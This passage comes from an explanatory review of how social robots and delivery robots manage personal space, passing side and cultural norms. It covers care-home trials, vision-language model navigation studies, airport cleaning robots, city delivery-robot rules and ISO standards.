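The difference between the full version and usual care was statistically significant, but much of it came from the fall in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of those residents may have felt worse because their neighbours got a robot and they didn't.

Testing the value of cultural knowledge requires comparing the two robots, and the paper reports no significant difference between them in residents' health or wellbeing. After two weeks, residents rated the full version's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the limited version's at 21.3. With groups this small, chance alone could shift that difference by about 3 points either way. Residents may have been equally content with a robot that started without cultural knowledge and then learned, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

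The trial didn't test spacing. Researchers placed the robot within 3 feet (0.9 m) of the resident and asked how close it should be, so they didn't need to guess from the resident's culture. For safety, the robot then stayed in place for the whole session and only turned to face the resident. The knowledge base could supply an approach distance for each culture, but the robot never approached anybody.

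### A greeting robot that reads badges

*S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent greeting robot, designed for events such as conferences, that avoids judging people by their looks. The robot scans a visitor's badge, looks up the nationality the visitor gave at registration and chooses a greeting, such as a bow for Japan or a nod for Nigeria. If it finds no match, it nods and says hello. This is more respectful than inferring nationality from a face or clothes, but nationality is still a poor guide to how someone wants a robot to greet them. Hussain and colleagues recognise this and suggest asking visitors to choose a greeting when they register. They also warn that a robot performing a Namaste could seem patronising.

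The robot adapts its greeting to culture, but it greets people of every nationality within the same range of distances, 0.5 to 2.5 m. The paper says this range is consistent with Hall's social zone, but that zone runs from 1.22 to 3.66 m. The team built a prototype from a laptop, a webcam, a distance sensor and a few motors but hasn't tested it with users, so the paper provides no evidence that people prefer a culturally adapted greeting.

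The camera also estimates whether the visitor is relaxed or stressed, and the robot makes smaller gestures for someone who seems stressed. In *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions*, Bilen, Kivrak and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that set its distance according to a person's emotion. It kept 0.5 m from a happy person, 1 m from a neutral one and 1.5 m from an angry one. The researchers told it which emotion to assume, so they didn't test whether it could recognise emotions.

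They also surveyed 70 people, who rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement that they want others to stay farther away when angry averaged 3.98. The statement that they don't mind strangers coming closer when happy averaged 3.14, which is not significantly above the midpoint. Responses to pictures of the robot's paths showed a similar pattern. These results give some support for having a robot that reads faces back off from angry people, but little for having it come closer to happy ones.

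Reading faces also requires consent. The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, but someone who walks into a museum has not. Hussain and colleagues argue that entering a public space shouldn't count as consent to face detection, and that people should be able to opt in and to use the robot without it. A moving robot has to detect people to avoid hitting them, but it can do that with a laser scanner at leg height. It needs to recognise people only if it has to remember their preferences between visits. Even willing participants may behave differently when they know they are being observed, as Papadopoulos and colleagues note about the residents in their trial, whom researchers monitored by video.

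### Whose norm applies in an airport?

A care robot can get to know a few residents over months, but an airport robot works among strangers. SPENCER, a European project that ran from 2013 to 2016, built one to guide passengers with connecting flights through Schiphol airport in Amsterdam.

Much of the project concerned groups. The robot tracked people with lasers and cameras, and its software estimated who was travelling together from how close they walked and how similar their speeds and directions were. The robot could then go round a family instead of through it, and check that the passengers it was guiding were still following. The project also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how socially acceptable different paths were.

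SPENCER's evidence on culture is limited. The project's small online survey, by Joosse and colleagues, used only a virtual robot. The airport trials don't appear to have compared travellers from different countries, so they can't show whether Dutch and Chinese passengers want different distances from a guide robot.

Even with good data for every country, a robot at Schiphol would have to decide whose norm to follow. It should pass people on the side that is customary locally, because if it switched to the left for a visitor from Tokyo, it would block the passengers behind her.

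Distance is different because the robot can often give each person a different amount of room. Suppose two travellers stand 2 m apart and a robot half a metre wide has to pass between them, which leaves 1.5 m to divide. If one wants 1 m and the other is content with 50 cm, the robot can satisfy both by passing off-centre. If both want 1 m, it has to compromise, and an equal split gives each of them 75 cm.

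Following the norm of whoever is nearest would work less well in a crowd. The nearest person changes every second or two, so the robot would keep changing its clearance, and people farther ahead couldn't predict its path. If 80% of passengers are content with 80 cm and 20% want 120 cm, a robot that follows the majority comes too close to the other 20%, although it could often easily give them the extra 40 cm.

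Usually the robot knows nobody's preference and needs a default. The best default depends on how much worse it is to be too close than too far away. If each centimetre too close is three times as bad as each centimetre too far, the robot should choose a distance that satisfies three-quarters of people. With an average of 1 m and a standard deviation of 32 cm, that is

100 + (0.67 × 32) ≈ 122 cm

for stopping to talk. This protects people who want more room without guessing where anyone comes from. When a passenger asks for help, the robot can move closer if she invites it to, or ask whether the distance suits her. After three clear reactions like those in the Croatian example, its uncertainty would be only 11 cm, and the same rule would have it stop at about 94 cm.

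## Stating the local rule in words or as a setting

A robot that learns from people's reactions still needs a rule to start from, and a designer who knows the local rule could state it. The designer could describe the rule in words to a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Such a model may already have picked up many social rules from its training data, so the designer might not have to write them all down. The designer could also give the robot a few numerical settings, such as distance and passing side, which an operator can change on site.

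### Choosing among safe paths

In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language model choose only among paths that a conventional planner has checked for collisions. They use Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Its camera and laser scanner locate the people nearby, and a prediction network makes 20 forecasts of where they will walk over the next 2.4 seconds. The software adds these forecasts to the cost map, giving later positions less weight.

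The planner then searches for routes to the goal through various intermediate points, so it also finds detours that a shortest-path search would miss. It merges similar routes, keeps three to six and draws them as numbered lines on the camera image. The vision-language model describes each path in a sentence, picks a number and gives a reason. The robot keeps moving while the model does this, so it then follows whichever of its current safe paths is closest to the one the model picked. A modified version of ORCA handles last-moment avoidance.

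The team took 4,851 images from SCAND, a set of recordings of human-driven robots in Austin, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the path that best followed "common social conventions that most people obey daily". They then trained the robot's own model, the smaller and faster Qwen2.5 7B, to give the same answers. The prompt names no country, so the robot's idea of what most people do comes from GPT-4o's answers about pictures of one city. The team works in Singapore, where pedestrians tend to pass on the left, but didn't test which side the robot chose.

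The tests used four staged scenes:

| Scene | What the team expected of the robot |
|---|---|
| Someone on a ladder wipes a glass wall | Make a wide detour in case the person falls |
| Two people talk as they walk, with a third walking alone | Not pass between the two who are talking |
| One person photographs another while a third uses a phone | Stay out of the line between camera and subject |
| People queue at a vending machine | Not cut through the queue |

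Fang and colleagues tested their method and five other navigation methods three times in each scene. They counted a personal-space violation as time the robot spent within 25 cm of anyone. In the ladder scene, the robot spent no time that close with the new method or with four of the other five. In the scene with the walking pair, it spent no time that close with the new method or one other, and between 0.2 and 5 seconds with the remaining four. Fang and colleagues report that their method had the lowest share of violation time in all four scenes.

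The 25 cm limit is lenient. A robot that passed everyone at 30 cm would have a perfect score, although it would be well inside Hall's intimate zone. The time each robot spent in areas the team had marked as off limits, such as the space around the ladder, is more informative. Robots using the new method spent no time there, compared with 0.7 to 12.3 seconds for the others. In the scene with the walking pair, robots using two of the other methods also stayed out of the space between the talkers, but neither reached its goal within 90 seconds, while the robot using the new method took 28 seconds.

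The vision-language model therefore seems to add something to a distance rule, which treats a person on a ladder like anyone else. However, the team drew the off-limits areas and decided in advance what the robot should do, so the scores measure agreement with the team's expectations. The people in the scenes stood or walked where they were told and gave no ratings.

Forecasts of people's movements also helped the planner avoid cutting through groups before the model received any paths. Without forecasts, 39% of the planner's routes in ten test scenes cut through a group, compared with 9% with the full 2.4-second forecasts.

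Before building the system, the team asked 54 people to choose one of three or four paths on each of several SCAND images, and asked a vision-language model the same question 12 times per image. For most images, one of the model's two most frequent choices matched a favourite among the participants. This is weak evidence, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one half the time when there are four paths and two-thirds of the time when there are three.

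### Explanations written by people

Human annotators could supply the judgements instead of GPT-4o. In *Social-LLaVA*, Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) selected 2,000 scenes from SCAND in which the robot met people, and collected more than 40,000 written answers about them. For each scene, annotators described what the robot saw, predicted what people would do, reasoned about the right response, named an action and explained it. The team used this dataset, called SNEI, to train Social-LLaVA, a version of the open model LLaVA.

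Fifteen judges rated three models' answers to 50 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For the choice of action, Social-LLaVA averaged 4.19, against 3.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.77 for GPT-4V. In one example, a pillar partly blocked a narrow passage and someone was approaching from the other end. Social-LLaVA chose to stop and let the person through, while the other two chose to continue, which would have blocked the way. Much stronger general models have since appeared, so the result mainly shows that a small model can learn from a modest number of careful explanations.

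Written explanations suit some norms better than others. An annotator can easily write that the robot should wait because someone is crossing its path, but people can't fully state a tacit norm. The annotators described distances in words such as "close" or "moderate", so a model trained on their answers learns when to give way but not how many centimetres to leave.

The robot that ran Social-LLaVA had the same limitation. Fixed code turned the model's sentences into one of three movements: go straight, turn left or turn right. Payandeh and colleagues call the step from language to movement an open problem. They also warn that the model may do worse in another country or culture because all of its scenes come from SCAND.

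### Small changes in wording

An operator who states a rule in words also needs the model to respond to the rule rather than to incidental phrasing. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) tested this with images from SNEI and from MUSON, a similar collection. They compared the action each model chose, such as "stop" or "turn left", with the one annotators chose. The table shows how often GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, and a small TinyLlama-based model fine-tuned for it agreed with the annotators.

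| Instruction | GPT-4o, 60 SNEI images | TinyLlama, 160 MUSON images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 38% |
| A basic description of the role | 50% | 34% |
| The same, plus: explain your reasoning and compete against humans | 63% | 54% |
| The same, plus: explain your perception and reasoning and compete against other AI systems | 55% | 27% |
| The same, plus: explain your perception and reasoning and compete against your past self | 58% | 56% |

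None of these instructions mentions a country, a side or a distance. Yet the small model's agreement with the annotators doubled when the wording changed from "other AI systems" to "your past self". That increase is much too large to come from the choice of test images, although differences between training runs might explain part of it. GPT-4o's results varied less, with only eight images out of 60 separating its best and worst on SNEI. That difference could be chance, especially since Xiao and Yamasaki tried 11 conditions.

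The agreement scores are strict because they count only one action per image as correct, when several might be polite. The sensitivity to wording matters more to anyone who wants to state a local rule. If a robot behaves differently after an operator adds "You are in Japan" to its instructions, the cause may be the change in wording rather than the reference to Japan.

### Do the models know local norms?

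A robot told to follow local custom in Tokyo can fail in three ways. Its model may lack the information that people there tend to pass on the left. The model may include the custom but fail to detect that it applies, for instance because it misclassifies an oncoming walker as someone standing still. Or it may determine that the robot should leave someone more room but fail to convert this into a distance in metres.

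*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a model fails because it doesn't know a norm or because it doesn't see the relevant detail, though it doesn't test navigation. Its 3,272 pairs of images cover 16 countries, and the two images in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as whether a gift plate in Japan shows three fish or four. The Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. The prompt names the country, and the model has to say whether the behaviour in each image is significant, offensive or neutral there. The model scores only if it gets both images right, which would happen about 11% of the time by random guessing.

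The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right. GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, but this rose to 45.3% when the researchers replaced each image with a written description, so part of the problem was recognizing what the images showed. Even with descriptions, GPT-5.2 got more than half the pairs wrong, which suggests missing knowledge or poor reasoning about the norm. Models did worst on countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. Newer models are now available and may do better. *NormViz* doesn't show the same image under different country names, so it can't test whether a model changes its answer when only the country changes.

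Other tests touch on distance but not on local differences. In *EgoNormia* (2025), models answered questions about norms in first-person videos, with proxemics as one of seven categories. The best model at the time scored 54% over all categories, compared with 92% for people. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) is closer to a robot's task. It compares models' answers about where people are, how they are moving and how they relate to each other with answers from several human annotators. But its scenes, those behind Social-LLaVA and the training images for the path-choosing robot all come from SCAND, which was recorded in Austin. A model could therefore do well on all of this material with no information about how people walk elsewhere.

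Two studies give reasons for caution about putting culture in the prompt. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025) used a language model to write touch gestures for particular cultures. Participants found many of them too intimate or unnatural, especially when a robot was to touch a person. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) varied how a person was described, including by nationality, religion and disability, in tasks that included deciding how close a robot should come. It found a pattern of discrimination across its tests. For example, models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

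Azeem and colleagues were looking for unfair treatment, so a robot that kept farther from people of one nationality would be a warning sign. In a test of cultural knowledge, the same behaviour might count as correct. Stating the rule for a place instead of a nationality avoids most of this conflict, because the robot then treats everyone in the building the same way.

No published test appears to keep a navigation scene fixed, change the country and check whether the model's choice follows the local norm. A test of which side to pass on would be simple to build. Researchers could show a model a corridor with two paths, one passing a walker on the left and the other on the right, and change only the city in the prompt. Based on Marpally and colleagues' recordings, the expected answers would be left for the museum in Japan and right for Bonn and Michigan.

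The test would need two controls. The first would mirror each image to check whether the model favors one side of the picture. The second would swap Bonn for Michigan, which should not change the model's choice. If that swap changed the choice as often as swapping Bonn for Tokyo did, the cause would be sensitivity to wording rather than knowledge of the local norm. The researchers could also ask the model in plain text which side people in Tokyo pass on. If it answered correctly but chose the wrong path in the image, the failure would be in applying the norm rather than recalling it.

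### From words to centimetres

Unlike a passing side, which is either left or right, a distance has to be a number, and vision-language models are less reliable at judging distances than at describing scenes. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 23 models explore real indoor scenes by moving between photographs, then answer questions about them. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 87.5% for comparing distances but only 54% for estimating them. An estimate earned full marks if it was within 5% of the true distance and none if it was off by half or more, so 54% is roughly what a model would score if every estimate were off by a quarter. People given the most useful views scored 98% for comparing distances and 65% for estimating them.

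That accuracy is enough to tell a near person from a far one, but not to adjust personal space. An error of 25% at 1 m is 25 cm, more than the 20 cm difference between the Arab and German participants who stood with the Nao robots. *Metric-Bench* (2026) found that models were better at estimating how far away an object is than how far apart two objects are. A robot using such a model might therefore judge its own distance from a person reasonably well but misjudge whether it could fit between two people.

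Measuring tools remove most of this error. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.46 out of 1 when it estimated distances directly. A model that could call programs to locate objects in three dimensions and calculate the gap between them scored 0.94 when those programs had perfect location data, 0.03 below a script using the same tools. A robot with a laser scanner already has good location data, so there is little reason to have a language model guess distances from a picture.

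When Fang and colleagues asked a vision-language model to draw a path, it often drew a straight line to the goal that ignored obstacles and people. It was much more useful when the planner drew the paths and the model only had to choose one.

Accurate measurement doesn't settle how many centimetres a phrase such as "not too close" should mean, and words for distance vary between languages. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, asked 320 native speakers of English and Chinese to interpret words for near and far things, such as "this" and "that". English speakers separated near from far reliably but struggled to take another person's perspective, whereas Chinese speakers switched perspective easily but tolerated more ambiguity about far things. Five language models showed no such difference and reasoned as if in English. If an operator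 in Shanghai writes "keep this far away", the robot may therefore interpret the phrase as an English speaker would, or may not interpret it sensibly at all, a problem the operator can avoid by giving the distance as a number.

### Too slow for a corridor

Language models also take time to answer. In their review *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) put the delay at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, but a robot among people needs to update its movement about ten times a second. Even a lightweight model that they cite as an efficient design processes only 1.524 images per second, or one every 0.66 seconds.

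In the 2 m corridor, the robot and the walker approach each other at a combined 2.3 m/s. The gap shrinks by 23 cm between updates of a controller that runs ten times a second, by 1.5 m while the lightweight model processes one image, and by nearly 7 m during a three-second delay. If the model is slow, they may meet before it outputs which side the robot should take.

For this reason, Cai and colleagues favour systems in which the model provides social guidance and a conventional planner drives the robot. The guidance can be a choice among paths, as on the Spot robot, or an extra social cost for the planner to add. The robot can keep moving between updates, but the guidance it follows may be out of date. On Spot, the model receives only the current image and has no memory, so its guidance can miss a queue that has moved out of view. The model also runs on a server with a powerful graphics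 processor, so the robot needs a network connection to get new guidance. The review adds that a planner can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave badly if the prompt left out something people care about.

### Four settings instead of a sentence

Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SoGuDiff*, replace the sentence with four numbers between −1 and +1. An operator can change them while the robot is running, without retraining it:

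| Setting | Towards −1 | Towards +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Passes closer to people | Keeps farther away |
| Passing side | Keeps left | Keeps right |
| Yielding | Puts its own progress first | Gives way and avoids cutting in front of people |
| Groups | Cares less about splitting groups | Goes around groups |

A setting of 0 means ordinary behaviour or, for the passing side, no preference.

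The training examples came from a hand-written penalty function, much like Kirby's. For each simulated scene, a program generated many possible paths and scored them on closeness to people, approaching from behind, passing on the wrong side, cutting in front of someone, splitting groups, smoothness and progress. It kept several of the best-scoring paths because there is often more than one polite way past a group. Each example had only one nonzero setting.

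The distance setting changes the radius of the zone around each person, from about 0.5 m at −1, through 1.2 m at 0, to 3.7 m at +1. These values are Hall's boundaries, rounded. The robot's "ordinary" distance is therefore the outer edge of Hall's personal distance.

A diffusion model then learned to produce such paths. During training, a program adds random noise to the example paths and the network learns to predict that noise. To plan, it starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps until a path remains. At each step, the software combines several predictions:

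ε = ε_scene + Σ wᵢ (ε_scene,i − ε_scene)

Here ε_scene is the noise the network predicts from the scene alone, and ε_scene,i is its prediction when it also receives setting i. The difference between them is the effect of that setting, and the weight wᵢ amplifies it. The weights add up to 5, so a single active setting has a weight of 5 and four active settings have a weight of 1.25 each. Finally, a separate program adjusts the path so that the robot can physically follow it and keep a minimum clearance, or stops the robot if it can't make that adjustment.

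### Did the robot obey?

The passing-side setting worked best. Schaible and colleagues ran the system in 500 simulated scenes and scored which side the robot kept to, from −1 (always left) to +1 (always right). Setting it to +1 gave a score of 0.76, and −1 gave −0.71. If each encounter counts fully as left or right, the robot kept right about 88% of the time at +1 and left about 85% of the time at −1. Half settings of ±0.5 gave almost the same results, so the setting mostly determines which side the robot favors, not how strongly, which suits a passing-side convention. The robot kept left more reliably than the program that had produced its examples, which did so about 78% of the time.

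The distance setting was less even:

| Distance setting | Zone radius in the examples | Average distance to the nearest person | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 m | 2.27 m | 0% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 m | 2.29 m | 0% |
| 0 | 1.2 m | 2.38 m | 4% |
| +0.5 | 2.1 m | 2.75 m | 9% |
| +1 | 3.7 m | 3.28 m | 5% |

Raising the setting from 0 to +1 increased the average distance by 90 cm, but lowering it from 0 to −1 reduced the distance by only 11 cm. The average hides some of the effect because it covers the whole run, including times when nobody was close. At −1, the robot spent 2.4% of the time less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, compared with 0.4% at 0. Still, an operator who wants the robot to pass people at 70 cm instead of 90 cm can't tell from these figures which number to enter.

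The other two settings also changed the robot's behaviour as intended. Changing the yielding setting from −1 to +1 cut the time spent in a pedestrian's path from 3.0% to 0.6%. The same change to the group setting cut the time spent inside groups from 20% to 7.5%. But the maximum distance setting cut that time to zero, so an operator who wants the robot to avoid groups may do better with the distance setting. Schaible and colleagues say the group setting is harder to learn because the network has no explicit information about who belongs together.

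The settings interfere with each other, which matters for local calibration. When all four were at +1, the robot kept right only about 70% of the time. When it was set for more distance, the left side and less yielding, it kept left only about 62% of the time. In a building where everyone keeps left, that robot would take the wrong side in more than a third of encounters. The distance setting alone also affected which side the robot took. At +1, with no side preference, it passed on the right about 62% of the time. A company that tested each setting separately would miss these effects.

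All these figures come from simulations in which the pedestrians ignored the robot. The team also ran the system on a wheeled robot with a laptop, at ten updates a second, and reproduced left-side and right-side passing. Those runs were demonstrations, and the people the robot passed did not rate it, so nobody has yet shown that a particular setting suits a particular place.

But the training method doesn't depend on Hall's distances. Schaible and colleagues note that recordings of real pedestrians could replace the simulated examples if they had similar labels, so a designer could base the distance setting on the distances people actually keep at several sites.

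They also suggest that the robot could choose its own settings from what it perceives. The passing side stays the same throughout a building, so the robot doesn't need to choose it, and an installer can set it once after watching how people walk there. But a ladder or a queue may appear at any time. A vision-language model could raise the distance setting while the robot is nearby, even if it takes a second or two to notice the ladder, and the planner would still work out the exact distances.

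## Robots on public pavements: city rules, standards and what people do

A company that puts robots on a public pavement can't choose every setting. A city may limit their speed or decide who gives way, and passers-by settle the rest in each encounter. Some of the closest observations of encounters between robots and passers-by come from *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), which analyses six hours of video of two commercial cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in three public areas of a large European airport. The researchers picked out 40 noteworthy moments and transcribed 22 short clips movement by movement. Because they chose clips that illustrated a problem clearly, the study can show how an encounter goes wrong but not how often.

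### Who gave way in the airport

In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall towards a robot. The robot would probably have cleared their path in time if it had kept going, but it stopped in the middle of it. Both groups stopped too for a few seconds, then walked round the robot, one group on each side. Just after they set off, the robot started again and headed into the path of the mother and child. She had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

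When a person stops like this, it usually means "after you". The robot's stop was not a signal to go ahead, but the passengers had no other way to interpret it. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, which earlier work had also found with self-driving cars. People who step aside expect the other party to adjust in turn, but this robot drove into the space they had just chosen, so they had to give way twice.

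In another clip, three people were queuing at a café when a robot headed for the gap between the first and the second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, and the second person made still more room. Instead of using the gap, the robot turned its steering wheel fully right, then fully left, and drove round the far side of the queue, where the third person had to move out of its way. Software that finds groups by looking for people who walk together, as SPENCER's did, might have missed this queue, because people in a queue may be strangers.

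The robot went back and forth outside a busy toilet, about a metre from the doors. It drove between a couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its way, and then stopped in front of the door. A rule about distance from people wouldn't have protected the bags, even though anyone waiting there could see whose they were.

The right behaviour could also change within minutes. A robot cleaned around a closed gate without bothering anyone, but it got stuck among passengers getting off when a plane arrived, and a supervisor had to drive it away. The cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter, which solved a problem that no distance setting could have fixed.

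The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the airport considered them a success. But Brown and colleagues doubt this is good enough, because the frustrations add up and the cleaners have to supervise the robots. A single three-second delay hardly matters, but someone who met 20 such robots on the way to work would lose a minute every morning.

### City and state rules

North American authorities have treated delivery robots very differently. The D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* sets out the rules for Washington. OTMA, a transport association in Pittsburgh, summarizes Pennsylvania's rules, and San Francisco Public Works sets out San Francisco's in its permit conditions. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports Toronto's ban.

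| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | A robot has a pedestrian's obligations and rights of way, but must yield to traffic |
| Pennsylvania | A robot must yield to, or safely navigate around, all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas |
| San Francisco | An operator must stay within 30 feet (9 m) of a robot during testing, and companies may not test on streets the city classes as high-injury |
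| Toronto | No delivery robots on pavements or in cycle lanes since 2021 |

None of these rules specifies how much room a robot must leave a pedestrian, though Pennsylvania's does put the duty on the robot. In Washington, the robot must always give way to people on foot if "traffic" includes them. If it doesn't, robots and walkers have equal rights on the pavement and are left to settle who gives way as two walkers would. Walkers do this by a tacit norm, so the law in effect requires the robot to follow that norm too.

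Chicago is still running a trial. The Chicago Mayor's Office (2022) announced an ordinance to let small robots carry food on pavements and crossings. The city licensed Coco in November 2024, and a second company, Serve, started in September 2025. Both told CBS News that their robots never exceed 5 mph and slow down near pedestrians.

That limit is 2.2 m/s, compared with a walking speed of about 1.3 m/s. In Lausanne's sparse crowds, pedestrians left a robot about 39 cm more room for each extra metre per second. If that pattern held at 2.2 m/s, which is faster than the Lausanne robot went, people would leave about 35 cm more room than for a robot at walking speed. A speed limit therefore also partly regulates spacing, and is easier to check than a rule about distance.

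A Chicago resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to pause the delivery robot trial until the city publishes its findings on safety and accessibility, holds a hearing and sets clear rules. By 8 December 2025 it had more than 2,350 signatures and the organisers had collected over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). An early theme was robots blocking the way, for example by stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. One man stumbled over a robot as he turned a corner, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches. The reports indicate what people object to, and how closely robots pass them isn't the main complaint. Because people submitted the reports to a campaign, they can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are.

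On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement as they left their station. The company apologised and blamed a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Even if each robot had kept a polite distance from every pedestrian, the group would still have been in the way. City officials say the trial will end in May 2027 unless the council acts.

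Miami-Dade County in Florida tried to write rules for robots that were already on its pavements. Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026) reports that a committee approved the rules in October, while commissioners debated whether the robots were causing havoc or were cute. Cabrera (2026), in *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*, lists limits on speed, idling and where robots may go. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reports that by December the plan was in trouble because regulation would have cost more than the fees it brought in, which the county's code forbids.

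A clearance rule would probably cost even more to enforce. An inspector can measure speed from the kerb, but would need the robot's records to tell how close it came to someone and whether it had room to move over. MassRobotics' *Public-facing robots in shared spaces*, a report produced with two standards bodies and a robotics foundation, warns that without coordination cities will have fragmented rules and will impose bans in reaction to incidents.

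### ISO 4448 and the "shy distance"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing more uniform rules, the ISO 4448 series on public-area mobile robots. These robots travel on wheels or legs along pavements, cycle paths and indoor corridors without visible human help, though someone may drive them remotely. The only relevant part published so far is an overview, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes the problem but imposes no requirements on manufacturers.

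The overview defines a bystander as someone near a robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained. This is a more demanding starting point than in most experiments, where participants knew that a robot was coming. The overview also defines a "shy distance", the minimum that a robot "must attempt to maintain" from bystanders. An authority sets this distance, and other rules can then use multiples of it. For example, if a city set it at 50 cm, a robot might pass another robot at 25 cm (0.5 shy distances) but have to stay 1.5 m (3 shy distances) behind a person it is following.

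In this way, the law adapts distances to each place by applying a shared set of multiples to one local number. Because a robot only has to "attempt" 1 m, in the 2 m corridor it can move over, pass at 70 cm and carry on, whereas a strict minimum would force it to stop. However, a company can defend almost any close pass by arguing that its robot tried.

Cities Today reported a different version among the proposed principles for the standards, which was that robots would respect the distance "normally observed by humans walking or standing". An authority could follow both by measuring how people walk on its own pavements and setting the number to match. But people in Austin and Lausanne left robots more room than they left each other, so a distance copied from human walkers may be too short.

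The overview reserves separate parts of the series for robots' access to pathways, their behaviour there and their signals to people. Part 7, on behaviour, would cover yielding and passing. ISO received the proposal for it on 2 May 2024, and it doesn't appear to have advanced since. Part 5, on access, dates from the same day and was still a proposal in July 2026, according to ISO's project record.

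Part 3, on planning a few moments ahead, is further along, and ISO lists it as an approved project with a working draft. According to the proposal, which BSI's *Intelligent transport systems* published for comment in Britain, robots that plan only two to three seconds ahead move jerkily and unpredictably. The delivery robot that changed lanes early in a Japanese hallway did so nearly five seconds before it met the walker. If it had planned only two to three seconds ahead, it would have reacted at 3.4 to 5.1 m, about the distance at which people in the pilot study found the manoeuvre too abrupt.

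### ISO 13482 and bystanders

Manufacturers already have a safety standard, ISO 13482, for robots that work near people. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that it doesn't protect pedestrians and bystanders. The article mainly objects that the standard implicitly treats public spaces as having the same hazards as homes or offices. Public spaces differ, the article says, because of crowds, social norms about spacing, and people who misbehave towards robots.

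All three can turn a comfort problem into a safety problem. A robot that stops safely in an empty office may trip someone in a crowd, because the people behind can't see it. The robot that halted in the airport made a child run, although it touched nobody.

A revision of the standard is nearly finished. ISO members voted on a draft in late 2024, and ISO registered the final text in July 2025 but still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), extends the standard to commercial service robots and has clauses on collisions, braking, mental stress and people's awareness of robots. None of its clause headings mentions crowds, passing or personal space. It applies to robots that travel at up to 20 km/h, about four times walking speed, so its upper limit does not indicate a suitable speed on a pavement.

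The exclusions in the draft of ISO 13482 may matter more to bystanders than its requirements. The draft leaves out cleaning robots and self-driving cargo carriers that other standards cover, and it has no requirements for taking part in road traffic. Airport cleaners and many delivery robots may therefore fall outside it altogether. The final text could differ, but either way a certificate would be evidence that a robot is unlikely to injure people, not that it keeps a distance they find comfortable when it passes them.

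### What a lawful robot can still do wrong

The café encounter would probably have been lawful in Pennsylvania, because the robot endangered nobody and eventually navigated safely around the whole queue. A duty to yield can even encourage bad manners, since companies can comply most simply by making the robot stop whenever someone is near, and stopping caused the trouble in the airport hall.

People expect each other to do more than the law requires, such as showing early where they are going, using the space someone has made for them and acknowledging the favour. In Traffic Technology Today's *How R2D2 is inspiring sidewalk robot safety*, Bern Grush, who works on the ISO standard, suggests sounds that could serve as "excuse me", an apology or "thank you". Such sounds might have helped the café queue understand what the robot was doing. But people would still have to step aside, and constant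 apologies would be a nuisance on a busy street.

Legislators could try to write good manners into law, as Miami-Dade's proposed limit on idling does for one habit. The limit would address the sort of obstruction that Chicagoans reported, and it is practical because standing still in the way is easy to define. A law against splitting queues would be harder to write because it would have to define a queue, and the same problem would arise with bags outside a toilet and other things a robot might drive through. *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (World Economic Forum, 2025) describes the difficulty as turning fluid social negotiation into rigid decisions. A city can sensibly set rules for speed, yielding and the width a robot must leave clear, and judge other behaviour by complaints and observation.

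### Wheelchair users, blind people and children

A high average comfort rating can hide a serious failure. If 99 people rate a robot 5 out of 5 and one wheelchair user rates it 1 because they can't get past it, the average is still 4.96. The fewer people who have a need, the less it affects the average, however badly the robot treats them.

For a wheelchair user, the width of the gap matters more than personal space. If a robot half a metre wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.8 m wide, it leaves 65 cm on each side, which is enough for most people on foot but not for a wheelchair 70 cm wide. If it stops against one edge, it leaves a single gap of 1.3 m, which is wide enough for the wheelchair too. A planner designed to keep the robot away from people on either side may still put it in the middle. Robertson told CBS News that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among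 those affected in Chicago.

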